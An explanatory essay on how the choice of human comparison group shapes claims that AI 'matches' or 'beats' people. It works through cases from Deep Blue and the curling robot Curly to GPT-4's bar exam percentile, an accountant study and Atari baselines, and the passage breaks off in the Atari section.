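# Choosing the human baseline for claims that AI matches or beats people

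## What a human baseline is and what a claim to beat humans leaves open

A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with that of an artificial intelligence (AI) system doing the same task. Early comparisons used board games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews contests between people and game-playing programs, from backgammon in the early 1990s through chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 to the video games StarCraft and Dota 2. More recently, researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, on exams written for lawyers and school leavers. The results tend to reach the public as a short claim that the machine "matches" or "beats" humans. Whether that claim is true depends on which humans took part, what rules they worked under and what the researchers did with their scores.

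A human baseline comes from a sample of people who represent a larger group, called the reference population, such as all adults, licensed accountants or ranked chess professionals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress toward general-purpose AI, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The proposal requires this schooling because real-world work draws on knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and through formal education. This reference population is reasonable for a test of general ability but would be a poor choice for a claim that AI matches or beats surgeons.

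A label is the word or phrase that a paper or headline uses for the human side, such as "expert", "elite", "professional", "a top player" or "world-class", which reports used for the teams that a curling robot beat. A ranking is more definite because it gives a position on a named list, within a given division and at a given date, such as "third on the women's world list in March". A rating is a number estimated from past results, and comparing two players' ratings predicts the score each should expect against the other. In the Elo system, which chess uses, players with equal ratings should each expect half the points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should expect about 76% of them.

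The last term is handicap, which here means any departure from the normal conditions of a contest that makes it harder for one side, intentionally or not. For example, a player has a handicap if her opponent has studied all her earlier games and she has seen none of the opponent's.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, calls "super-human performance" a vague term that could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual human, or humanity's entire collective ability. Burden is mostly concerned with the last of these, because people can't check the answers of a system at that level, or can do so only at prohibitive cost. A press release may well use the same term for a system that outscored some paid volunteers on a reading test.

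An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. Ten people take a test of 100 questions and score 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 75 and 90. The three who scored 45, 60 and 75 hold a professional licence in the subject. The person who scored 90 is an amateur who has read about it for years. Together the ten people solve 97 questions, counting a question as solved if at least one of them gets it right. An AI system takes the same test and scores 60.

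| Standard | Human score | Verdict on the system's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten people | 50 | Beats humans |
| Average of the three licence holders | 60 | Matches experts |
| Best individual | 90 | Falls short of the best human |
| All ten people together | 97 | Falls short of humans collectively |

All four verdicts are correct, and nobody has to falsify a number to move from one to another.

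Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, which is 70% in the example, rather than a single verdict. In their scheme, a system above the median, the middle of the human scores, matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. They also consider requiring the system to reach the highest human score, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. In a sample of ten, one person can change the maximum a lot. Leaving out the amateur lowers the best human score from 90 to 75, but the median only from 47.5 to 45.

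A percentile is more informative than "beats humans", but it depends on who is in the comparison group. The system that outscores seven of these ten people outscores only one of the three licence holders.

### The four parts of a claim

A reader can assess any claim of this kind by asking who the people were, under what conditions they competed, how the researchers combined their results, and how many results there were. The table above varies the people and the method of combination, but the conditions and the number of results can change the conclusion just as easily.

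The result depends on the test conditions. If the ten people had one hour, and a second hour would have gained each of them ten points, with two hours the average person would score 60 and the average licence holder 70. The same system would then match ordinary people and lose to experts. The result also depends on who was tested, because three licence holders are very few. Leaving out the one who scored 45 raises the expert average to 67.5, so the system falls short of it, while leaving out the one who scored 75 lowers the average to 52.5, so the system beats it.

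Published comparisons often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks (standard tests) for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, 47 of them as a number. Only one states a time limit for its human participants, and only one gives the resolution of the screen they looked at. A missing time limit does not make a baseline wrong, since the researchers may have let people take as long as they liked. But without that information, a reader cannot tell whether time pressure lowered a human score of, say, 80%.

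AI companies' reports on new models have the same gaps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that such reports may describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. Some reports give no human comparison even where one would be highly relevant. Under the standard, a company that uses a human baseline would describe the sample and how it recruited them, explain how it obtained their results, give the human statistics, and list any differences between the human and model versions of the test.

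### Deep Blue against Kasparov

The May 1997 match between IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov is about as simple as a real comparison gets, because it involved one human whose standing was not in doubt. Kasparov had been world champion since 1985, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives his rating at the time as 2820, the highest he had reached. The two sides played six games in New York under tournament rules, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws, so Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½. According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

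The people, the combination and the number are all clear in this match, which compared Deep Blue with the champion by total points over six games. The result still supports less than the headlines suggested. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists and admirers of the machine, asked whether it was now better than the best that mankind had to offer and answered, "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify by beating other leading players. Deep Blue therefore had no record against the rest of the elite, and they suspected that the style of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's great rival, might give it trouble.

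Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, a New York Times report, quotes a blunter critic, Lev Alburt, a former US champion who held that a hundred grandmasters could beat the machine. Alburt offered to bet $10,000 on Boris Gulko, a player outside the world's top 50. A lower-ranked player can sometimes beat a machine that beat the champion, because ratings predict results only on average and a particular opponent may find a weakness the champion missed. Burden raises the same difficulty in asking what to make of a chess system that could defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so Alburt's bet went untested. Later programs settled the wider question of whether people could still beat the best machines. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and for years now the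 strongest humans have had no real chance.

The match conditions caused the most argument. Kasparov complained that he had not been given the machine's earlier games. Weber records that after the last game Kasparov told reporters any further match would have to last at least ten games, have no IBM sponsorship and give him access to the computer's previous games. Fine explained in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, a report for MSNBC, that the rules of competitive chess would have required IBM to make those games available and prevented it from adjusting the machine during the match, which it was free to do in New York.

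There is some evidence that access to Deep Blue would have helped Kasparov. In a six-game match in Philadelphia in 1996, he lost the opening game to a previous version of the program. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he then studied its play, found its weaknesses, and won three of the remaining games and drew two. The IBM team prepared for the 1997 match in secret, although a smaller version of the machine toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov's games were public, and anyone could buy discs holding hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games.

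Canaan and colleagues, however, cite the Deep Blue team's own paper, which reports that the machine's opening preparation was most extensive in the lines the team expected from Kasparov, but that none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match. That weakens the idea that IBM won by studying its opponent, but it does not answer the complaint that Kasparov had no chance to study Deep Blue. He had prepared for a typical chess program of the day, and Schaeffer and Plaat blame him for refusing to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than the programs sold in shops. Seeing ten of its recent games might have changed his mind. He had also agreed to the terms beforehand, and he wrote afterwards that he did not want his objections taken as an excuse.

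The missing games were a handicap in the sense defined above. No one can say how many points Kasparov lost because of them, but the match was close enough that they could have mattered. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw, and a draw there would have left the match tied at 3–3. The accurate claim is that Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion over six games, at tournament speed, when he had not been able to study its play.

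### Decisions that rest on such claims

In 1997, prize money and IBM's share price were at stake. Claims about human performance now affect more consequential choices, such as whom to hire. News stories reported that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had passed the bar exam and beaten 90% of people on a US college admissions test. Burden argues that these stories led readers to expect a system as generally capable as a person. The bar exam works as a filter for human lawyers because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that legal work needs, but nobody had shown that the same was true of a language model. An employer choosing between a junior lawyer and a software subscription needs a comparison with lawyers doing legal work, whereas the exam result only gives a comparison with candidates answering exam questions. Results from games are even weaker evidence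 about jobs. Canaan and colleagues found that coverage of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, raised worries about lost jobs, though professional Go players are not a baseline for any other occupation.

Regulators and safety teams face the same problem. Burden notes proposals under which a company could deploy a large model only after the model passed certain safety evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of AI companies' own safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under their standard, companies should state what test result would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. If that threshold is based on human performance, it depends on which humans are chosen. Suppose, in the invented example, that a company has promised extra safeguards once a model matches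 experts. A score of 60 would trigger the safeguards if the baseline included all three licence holders, but not if it included only the two stronger ones.

A weak human baseline helps a company sell a model by making it look impressive, but a strong one helps if the company wants to avoid a safety threshold, because the model then appears to fall short of the people who would count as dangerous. The same company may publish both comparisons in one report, so a reader should check whether "expert" refers to the same people in each.

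## A worked case: the curling robot said to have beaten world-class teams

Curly, a curling robot developed at Korea University in Seoul, won three of the four matches that its developers reported in 2020. Deep Blue had played one man whose standing nobody disputed, but Curly played several people whom its developers did not name, and news reports called them professionals, national teams and world-class competitors. How impressive the three wins are depends on the rules of the matches, and judging those rules takes a little knowledge of curling.

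### How curling works

In curling, two teams take turns sliding granite stones, each weighing almost 20 kilograms, across the ice towards a circular target about 40 metres away. The target, called the house, has a radius of 1.83 metres. In the standard game a team has four players who throw two stones each. An end, which is roughly like an inning in baseball, is over once both teams have thrown their eight stones. The team with the stone nearest the centre scores one point for every stone it has closer than the opponents' best, and the other team scores nothing. The team that failed to score normally throws last in the next end, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can disturb its final stone. Championship games last eight or ten ends.

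After a player releases the stone, teammates can brush the ice in front of it. *A Case Study on Curling Stone and Sweeping Effect* explains that this briefly warms the surface and lets the stone travel farther. Sweepers can therefore make up for a throw that was too soft. *Olympic Ice Sports*, a review of research on elite performance, treats sweeping as a core skill and finds that results depend on both the quality of the throw and how hard the sweepers can press down.

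In mixed doubles curling, a man and a woman play as a pair. According to Human Kinetics' *Curling rules and how to play*, the main differences from the standard game are that each pair throws five stones per end instead of eight, one further stone per team is already on the ice when the end begins, and a game typically has eight ends. Wheelchair curling uses the same stones and ice as the standard game, but players deliver the stone from a stationary chair, either by hand or with a long stick that fits over the handle, and nobody sweeps.

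### The robot and its record

Curly is a pair of wheeled robots that share one computer program. One robot stands at the far end of the ice as the skip, or captain, and raises a camera on a long neck to locate the stones. The program simulates possible throws, chooses one and sends instructions to the other robot, which rolls forward, spins the stone and releases it.

The first version of the robot lost to a high school team. Korea University's *Smarter than AlphaGo, Curly's first competition with humans* (2018) describes the two-end match, played on 8 March 2018 against a team from Chuncheon Mechanical and Technological High School. By then, the program had used records of 160,000 throws from 1,321 international games. Park Se-young, reporting for Arirang News, gave the score as 3–0 to the humans and included an explanation that the robots had planned well but failed to adjust to the ice.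 In *Curly*, a short conference paper about this version, Won, Kim and colleagues (2018) wrote that it "performed well" against the school team, but they did not give the score.

Ice is difficult for a robot because it keeps changing. Officials sprinkle it with water droplets that freeze into small bumps, called pebble, and these wear down during play, so the same throw can end up somewhere else an hour later. A program can practise millions of throws in a simulation, but Seong-Whan Lee, who led the project, told UPI (2020) that even a few hundred may be impossible on real ice. There is also no time to retrain during a match. The developers therefore gave the next version information about its recent throws. This version compares where a stone was meant to stop with where it did stop, and corrects the next throw. It also makes a couple of calibration throws before each game.

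*An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling robots with human-like performance* (Won, Müller and Lee, *Science Robotics*, 2020) claims that the robot Curly reached "human-level performance" and won three of four "official matches" against "expert human teams". It identifies these as top-ranked women's teams and the reserve team of Korea's national wheelchair side. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tech Is Taking Over Olympic Curling* (2026), the robot lost the first match while it was still calibrating to the ice, then won the other three. It played the wheelchair reserves last, so it appears to have won two of its three matches against the women's teams.

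Even the number of opposing teams is uncertain. Won and Lee refer to women's "teams", but Yale Scientific's *Curly the Robot* (2021), which includes an interview with Lee, mentions only one.

### Two ends, ten stones and no brooms

The most detailed account of the conditions comes from Doug Suerich, who writes about curling as CurlingGeek. In The Curling News' *China responds to Mashable boast*, he reports that three of the four games lasted two ends and that the organisers scheduled five ends for the match against the wheelchair team. All four games followed mixed doubles rules, and neither side swept.

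| Format | Ends | Stones thrown per end | Stones thrown per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game, teams of four | 8 or 10 | 16 | 128 or 160 |
| Mixed doubles game | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Each of Curly's games against women | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Curly's match against wheelchair reserves | 5 (scheduled) | 10 | 50 |

On these figures, the four matches were scheduled for a total of 110 stones, fewer than in a single eight-end game between teams of four. The Curling News points out that nobody plays two-end games, and that even four- or six-end games are usually played at charity events and corporate outings. Won and Lee may have used "official" to mean only that these matches counted in their study, but a curler would expect an official match to follow some competition's rules.

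Curly won one game 4–0, but Suerich's description suggests it was closer than the score. With one stone left to throw in the first end, the robot had two in scoring position. It could have placed the last one gently in the house for three points, but it seems to have tried to knock out two opposing stones and score four. The shot jammed, and it scored one. In the second end, the Korean team had the last stone and a fairly simple double takeout, a shot that removes two opposing stones at once, which would have won or at least tied the game. They missed, and the robot scored three.

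Suerich concludes that "the humans beat themselves", which gives the robot slightly too little credit, since it had left its opponents needing the shot. Mistakes are part of curling, just as Kasparov's resignation in a drawn position was part of his match with Deep Blue. But a team that misses in the second end of an eight-end game has six more ends to recover, and this team had none. A single stone could therefore decide a match, and three wins in four would be weak evidence even from full-length games.

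Longer games could have favoured either side. The Curling News argues that a championship game would have been a much harder test of the robot's ability to adapt, because it lasts between two and two and a half hours and the ice changes a great deal in that time. But more ends would also have given the robot more throws to learn from, and its only defeat came while it was still adjusting.

Curly might have struggled to finish a full game within the sport's timing rules, though. Won and Lee give those rules as the reason there is no time to retrain during a match. Cosmos' *Curly's a competitor* quotes the developers' admission that one shot took "about one to two minutes", counting everything from gripping the stone to driving back. A game of 128 stones in two hours leaves just under a minute for each. At Curly's pace, its own 64 stones would take at least an hour and possibly more than two,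 not counting its opponents' throws.

Of the match conditions, reporters most often noticed the lack of sweeping. Sports Illustrated's *Machines Notch Another Victory in War vs. Humans With Curly* explains that the Korean teams played without brooms to make the matches fair, since the robot has no arms. The rule applied to both sides, but it handicapped the women, who gave up a skill they had trained for years and their only means of correcting a stone after release. Steven Passmore, a scientist at the University of Manitoba who has reviewed the research on curling, told IEEE Spectrum that robots without sweeping leave out "a huge chunk of potential" that humans bring to the game.

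People could have swept for both sides in the official matches. Grossman, in *Robots and humans can work together to master an ancient sport*, reports that Curly also played some games with people sweeping for it, and Lee thought the cooperation went very well. With sweeping, the women could have played something much closer to their usual game. A win for Curly's side would then have been a win for a mixed team of people and robots, which is a different claim from the one in the paper, but the human side would have been at full strength.

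### The match against the wheelchair team

The wheelchair reserves had far less to give up. Wheelchair curling has no sweeping, so they had learned to win by throwing accurately and choosing shots that need no correction, as Curly had to do. They were the only opponents who played the robot at their usual game. Their match was also scheduled to be the longest, at five ends instead of two. The Curling News suggests this match may have been the most accurate gauge of how the robot compared with people, and that seems right.

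A wheelchair team is a serious opponent. Wheelchair curling is a Paralympic sport with its own rules and technique. *The Proper Motor Control Model Revealed by Wheelchair Curling Quantification*, a study of elite players, describes how they hold the trunk steady while coordinating the upper arm, forearm, hand and stick to control the stone. The stick may be an advantage for some shots. The Curling News reports that many able-bodied curlers who have tried one found it fairly accurate, at least for knocking stones out, and championships for able-bodied players ban it.

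A better reason for caution is that these players were the national side's reserves, so beating them does not show that the robot would beat the first team. The match also used the mixed doubles format, which was less familiar in wheelchair curling and did not become a Paralympic wheelchair event until 2026. The match did not fully follow normal wheelchair rules either, since Curly rolled forward with its stone, while a wheelchair curler has to deliver from a standstill.

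Still, nobody had to give up sweeping for this match, which the developers labelled Match D. Grossman records that Lee singled it out as a "close match". A narrow win over these players is better evidence of Curly's ability than the 4–0 scoreline. Some reports left the match out. Boing Boing's *Chess, Go, curling — is no game safe?* (2021) reports that the robot won three out of four games against a women's team and mentions no other opponent.

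### From "expert" to "world-class"

Won and Lee's own labels were loose from the start. "Top-ranked" implies a ranking, but their summary of the results gives no list, position or date. In 2018, Won, Kim and colleagues had already called the high school team the "top-ranked Korean amateur high school curling team". The best team in a school league can be far below the best in the country. The Curling News complains that the 2020 paper identifies none of the players, which makes the label hard to check. Its staff did recognise Un-Chi Gim, one of Korea's top female players, and Suerich believes the women's team was strong, so "top-ranked" may have been fair for that team.

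Some of the claims were inflated before journalists were involved. *Learning Machines can Curl*, an abstract for a 2019 demonstration at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, lists the "Korea national wheelchair curling team" among the robot's opponents, without the word "reserve". *Deep reinforcement learning enables robot to beat humans in Olympic sport*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that Müller helps to direct, calls the opponents "top-level athletes". Korea University's *Prof. Lee Seong-whan and his team's paper published in Science Robotics* (2020) is more restrained. It puts the robot on the level of "experienced human players", which fits the evidence better than most descriptions.

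On the day the paper came out, UPI reported that Curly had beaten curlers from "South Korea's national teams", though Won and Lee had used "national" only for the wheelchair team. Sports Illustrated also reported a win over two national teams, but its article later described both opponents correctly. Cosmos called them the South Korean national women's and wheelchair teams, and added that the robot could beat some of the best curlers in the world.

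Smithsonian magazine's *Curly the Curling Robot Can Beat the Pros at Their Own Game* described the players as professionals, and credits UPI, Sports Illustrated and other outlets for much of its detail. NPR's *Robot Proves To Be Worthy Adversary In The Sport Of Curling* (2020) then cited Smithsonian magazine and told listeners that robots were coming for professional curling. The Curling News objects that curling is still largely an amateur sport with very few true professionals. NPR did call the contest an "exhibition match", which is more accurate than the paper's own term, "official matches".

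"World-class" comes from the headline of a short Scientific American item by Stix and DelViscio, *Watch a Robot AI Beat World-Class Curling Competitors*. Their text is careful: it uses "top-ranked", mentions the reserve squad and adds that nobody used brooms. Anyone who read past the headline would have learned more than from many longer articles.

| Report | Identifies the wheelchair team as reserves | Mentions that the humans did not sweep | Gives the number of ends |
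|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | No | No | No |
| Sports Illustrated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stix and DelViscio | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smithsonian magazine | No | Yes | No |
| Cosmos | No | No | No |
| Boing Boing | No | No | No |

The last column is the most damaging because nobody would guess that a "match" might last two ends. A reader who learns that the teams played without brooms can at least guess that something was missing.

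The largest exaggeration of the robot's opposition appeared two years before the paper, in an account of the match against the high school team. Atwell (2018), in *Curly, The Sport Curling Robot*, a blog post for an engineering community, said the opponents were the "Garlic Girls", the South Korean women who had won Olympic silver that February, and at one point called them Olympic champions. The post links to a paper that names a high school team as the opponent. Park's television report had opened with the Garlic Girls as background, so a hasty viewer could have mistaken them for the opponents. Atwell also says the robot played two games and lost the second, which may be a garbled account of a match with two ends.

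### What the developers set out to show

Won and Lee wanted to know whether a skill learned in simulation would work on real ice that changes with every throw, not whether their robot was the world's best curler. They conclude only that the gap between simulation and reality "can be narrowed". A comparison between two versions of the robot supports this better than the match results do. Yale Scientific reports that the adaptive version made significantly smaller errors in distance than a version without the adaptation. That result does not depend on how good the human opponents were.

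Lee also gave Yale Scientific a human baseline for throwing alone. Elite players miss their target by an average of 0.8 to 1.3 metres, he said, and Curly matched that. An average over many throws is less affected by one bad shot than the score of a two-end game is. It doesn't measure how well a player chooses shots, but it supports a claim of human-level throwing more directly than a 4–0 win does.

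The developers were also open about the lack of sweeping. *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling robots with human-like performance*, Microsoft Research's summary of the work, lists sweeping among the extreme changes that "deserve further investigation". Korea University had hoped to build sweeper robots during 2018. After the paper came out, Lee told Cottage Life for its article *Meet Curly* that research on them was continuing. In February 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that no robot could yet sweep.

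In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, Won and Lee call the precise reason Curly won "not clear" and offer three possibilities: the humans may have been too relaxed because they were only playing a robot, they may have suffered from nerves that a robot does not have, or the program's strategy may have been better than theirs. If the players were too relaxed, the matches understate how well they can curl, and the human baseline is too low. If they were nervous, the robot's steadiness is a real advantage that might matter even more in a championship. Suerich's account of the 4–0 game is evidence against the strategy explanation, at least in that game, because he thinks the robot's choice of shot in the first end lost it two points.

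A headline could have included the paper's own caution: "Robot that adapts to changing ice wins three of four short curling matches, played without sweeping, against strong Korean women and a reserve wheelchair team."

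## Choosing the population: ordinary people, working professionals or the best alive

Two of the claims made for Curly require comparisons with different people. Its developers needed elite players to throw stones to show that the robot throws as accurately as they do, but showing that it beats world-class teams would need games against teams near the top of a world ranking. A researcher should therefore write down the claim, in a form such as "this system scores higher than these people on this task", before recruiting people who fit it.

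Teams often test whoever is available and word the claim afterwards. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human baselines in AI research tend to come from people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online workers.

| Claim | People who can support it | People who cannot |
|---|---|---|
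| The system has an ordinary adult's general ability | A representative sample of adults | University students |
| The system can do a junior accountant's work | Junior accountants who do that work now | Accounting students, or partners in large firms |
| The system does as well on the bar exam as new lawyers | People who have just passed it | Everyone who sat it |
| The system is superhuman at a game | The best players known | A competent player with two hours' practice |

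A stronger group does not always make a better baseline. An employer who wonders whether software could do her bookkeepers' work needs to know how it compares with the people she would otherwise hire, and she learns little about that from hearing that it loses to the best accountant in the country.

### A representative sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline of adults with an upper secondary education, chosen as a representative sample. They want to sample widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability. Their tests would cover ten broad faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. These faculties aren't exclusive to any occupation, so there is no obvious group of experts to recruit instead.

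The schooling requirement leaves out a large part of humanity. People with less schooling would probably score lower on many of the tests, so excluding them raises the median, and a system that beats half the sample may well beat more than half of all adults.

The sample also contains very few people with any particular skill. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a sample of 1,000 will include about five, too few to support conclusions about lawyers. The top 1% of that sample is ten people, none of whom need be close to the best in the world. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities, and ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything. They also warn that their tests cannot replace trials of a system on the work it will do.

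Romero and colleagues would use the whole world's population as the reference. Nobody can test a sample of that population, so they start from existing results, including those from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-old students. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took it and the share who got it right, and ask it to estimate the share of everyone alive who would get it right. They convert that share, p, into a difficulty level, −log(p). With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

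To check the method, the researchers had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions of their instructions produced low errors. This is encouraging for populations similar to those already tested, but it is weaker evidence about adults who never went to school, because few tests of this kind have included them. Their baseline is largely an untested estimate from a language model.

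### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the points are for multiple-choice questions and half are for written answers.

The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, so Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. OpenAI's technical report cited none, but the researchers who ran the simulated exam had said in a footnote that the score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at exactly the 90th percentile.

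February is the wrong month for this purpose because most people first take the exam in July, after finishing law school, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who sat the February 2021 exam were repeating it. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez calculated how the same score would rank in other groups.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 300 |
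|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 70th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 64th |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 48th |

GPT-4's score of 298 ranks slightly lower, at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd of first-timers. Martínez estimates that 62 of every 100 first-timers scored below GPT-4, and that 31 scored below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 69 passed, and 31 of them scored below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beat about 45% of first-timers who passed. Martínez's abstract puts it at the 48th percentile of this group, which is the figure for a score of 300.

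The estimates for first-timers depend on assumptions. Martínez took their average score from official data, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected the conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the difference between February and July comes directly from the Illinois charts, without these assumptions, and it alone lowers GPT-4 from around the 90th percentile to below the 70th.

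The right group depends on the claim. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends first-time candidates for a general comparison and those who passed for a comparison with lawyers. Even those who passed are an imperfect stand-in for the profession, because they had just spent months revising for the exam. A tax lawyer with twenty years' experience might score lower than they did but be far better at tax law.

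GPT-4's total score also combines very different results on the two halves of the exam. Martínez estimates that, compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on the written answers. He doubts the written score because the lawyers who marked the answers had not trained as bar examiners and did not report using the official marking guidelines.

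### Where models stand on law exams now

The choice of comparison group matters most for a middling score. In Martínez's figures, the percentile for a score of 300 varies by 42 points across the four groups, but a score of 370 is at the 99th percentile or above in all of them.

On multiple-choice tests, the choice of population now makes little difference to whether current models match or beat people. GPT-4 answered about 76% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, and just under 80% with better instructions. Martínez estimated that the higher score would already have put it ahead of 82% of those who passed. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on models for legal and other professional work, gives 95.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Scores that high should beat nearly everyone in any of the four groups. The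 choice matters even less on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. GPT-4 scored 163, at the 88th percentile, while the median among students admitted to Harvard is 174. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a model with the maximum of 180, which no group of people can exceed.

Even with written answers, the same results can support different conclusions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares eight models with 42 students on essays from the Thai bar exam. The two best models scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best student. The average model scored 13.1 and the average student 12.0. Someone could report that AI beats the average student, that five of the eight models did no better than the median student, or that the average model fell short of the usual pass mark of 15.

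Other studies differ in whom they choose as the human standard:

- *TW-LegalBench* (2026) uses the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, which five models met. The best three approached the average score of the candidates who were successful.
- *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) uses the top scorers on Indian law exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four multiple-choice exams, but on written papers from the exam for Supreme Court advocates, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total.
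- At the University of Maryland, law professors graded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their own students. It earned grades from A+ to B+, which they call "far short of superhuman" in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

Anyone who wants to repeat Martínez's exercise will need new data, because a new version of the US bar exam has a scale of 500 to 750 and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction*, published by NCBE, which writes the exam, reports this change. It also notes that states define "first-time" candidates differently, so a comparison with that group needs to define it.

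### Twelve accountants

In October 2026 the company Mercor published a comparison of AI models and accountants on accounting tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, summarises the results under the heading that AI "now outperforms junior accountants". Mercor hired 12 accountants and gave them four tasks based on the month-end close, when accountants check and complete a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

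The accountants scored about 37% on average, and the best of them about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement, so it compared unaided people with AI.

It is unclear which accountants these 12 people represent. Barton calls them junior, but says all were licensed CPAs (certified public accountants, the main US qualification) with about five and a half years' experience on average. Many firms would no longer call an accountant with that licence and experience junior. The page's search-engine title is "Frontier Models Outscore CPAs". The people who wrote the tasks had expected juniors to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%, so the result was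 closer to what they expected of juniors. The 12 may have been junior in skill, or the tasks may have been harder for people than their writers thought.

"Junior" is the more cautious label, because a model that beats licensed accountants with five years' experience presumably beats recent graduates as well. But someone who runs an accounting firm would draw different conclusions about her staff from the two descriptions, and she can't tell from an average of five and a half years how many of the 12 were near the start of their careers.

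The tasks are a bigger problem for a claim about jobs. Mercor simplified them from its accounting benchmark, a set of 100 tasks on which the best models score only about 71%, according to the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The task writers had originally designed them to make models fail, with easily missed details and mistakes that compound, so one overlooked number could ruin a person's score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. One of the task writers told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

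Barton is open about most of this. He writes that the study does not show accountants are replaceable, because it left out work such as dealing with clients, and that Mercor considered not publishing the results for fear that people would misinterpret them. Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies human experts to train and test AI. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Although this interest is no reason to doubt the scores, it is a reason for an outside group to repeat the test with accountants it recruits and describes independently.

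The study shows only that Claude Opus 5 outscored 12 licensed accountants on four simplified month-end tasks, which is narrower than the claim in its heading. The result is still remarkable, given Barton's report that the best models scored below the average accountant on the same tasks 18 months earlier.

### Atari games and the world records

"Superhuman" calls for the best people known, and research on Atari games shows what happens when researchers use somebody else. Since the early 2010s they have tested learning programs, called agents, on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

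human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the agent's score in a game, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a reference person's score. Random play therefore scores 0% and the reference person scores 100%.

That person was a professional games tester. DeepMind introduced the comparison in 2015 with an agent called DQN. Its researchers let the tester practise each game for about two hours, then averaged the tester's scores over around 20 attempts of up to five minutes each. This is a sensible way to find out how a competent person does at an unfamiliar game, but it does not show how well people can play.

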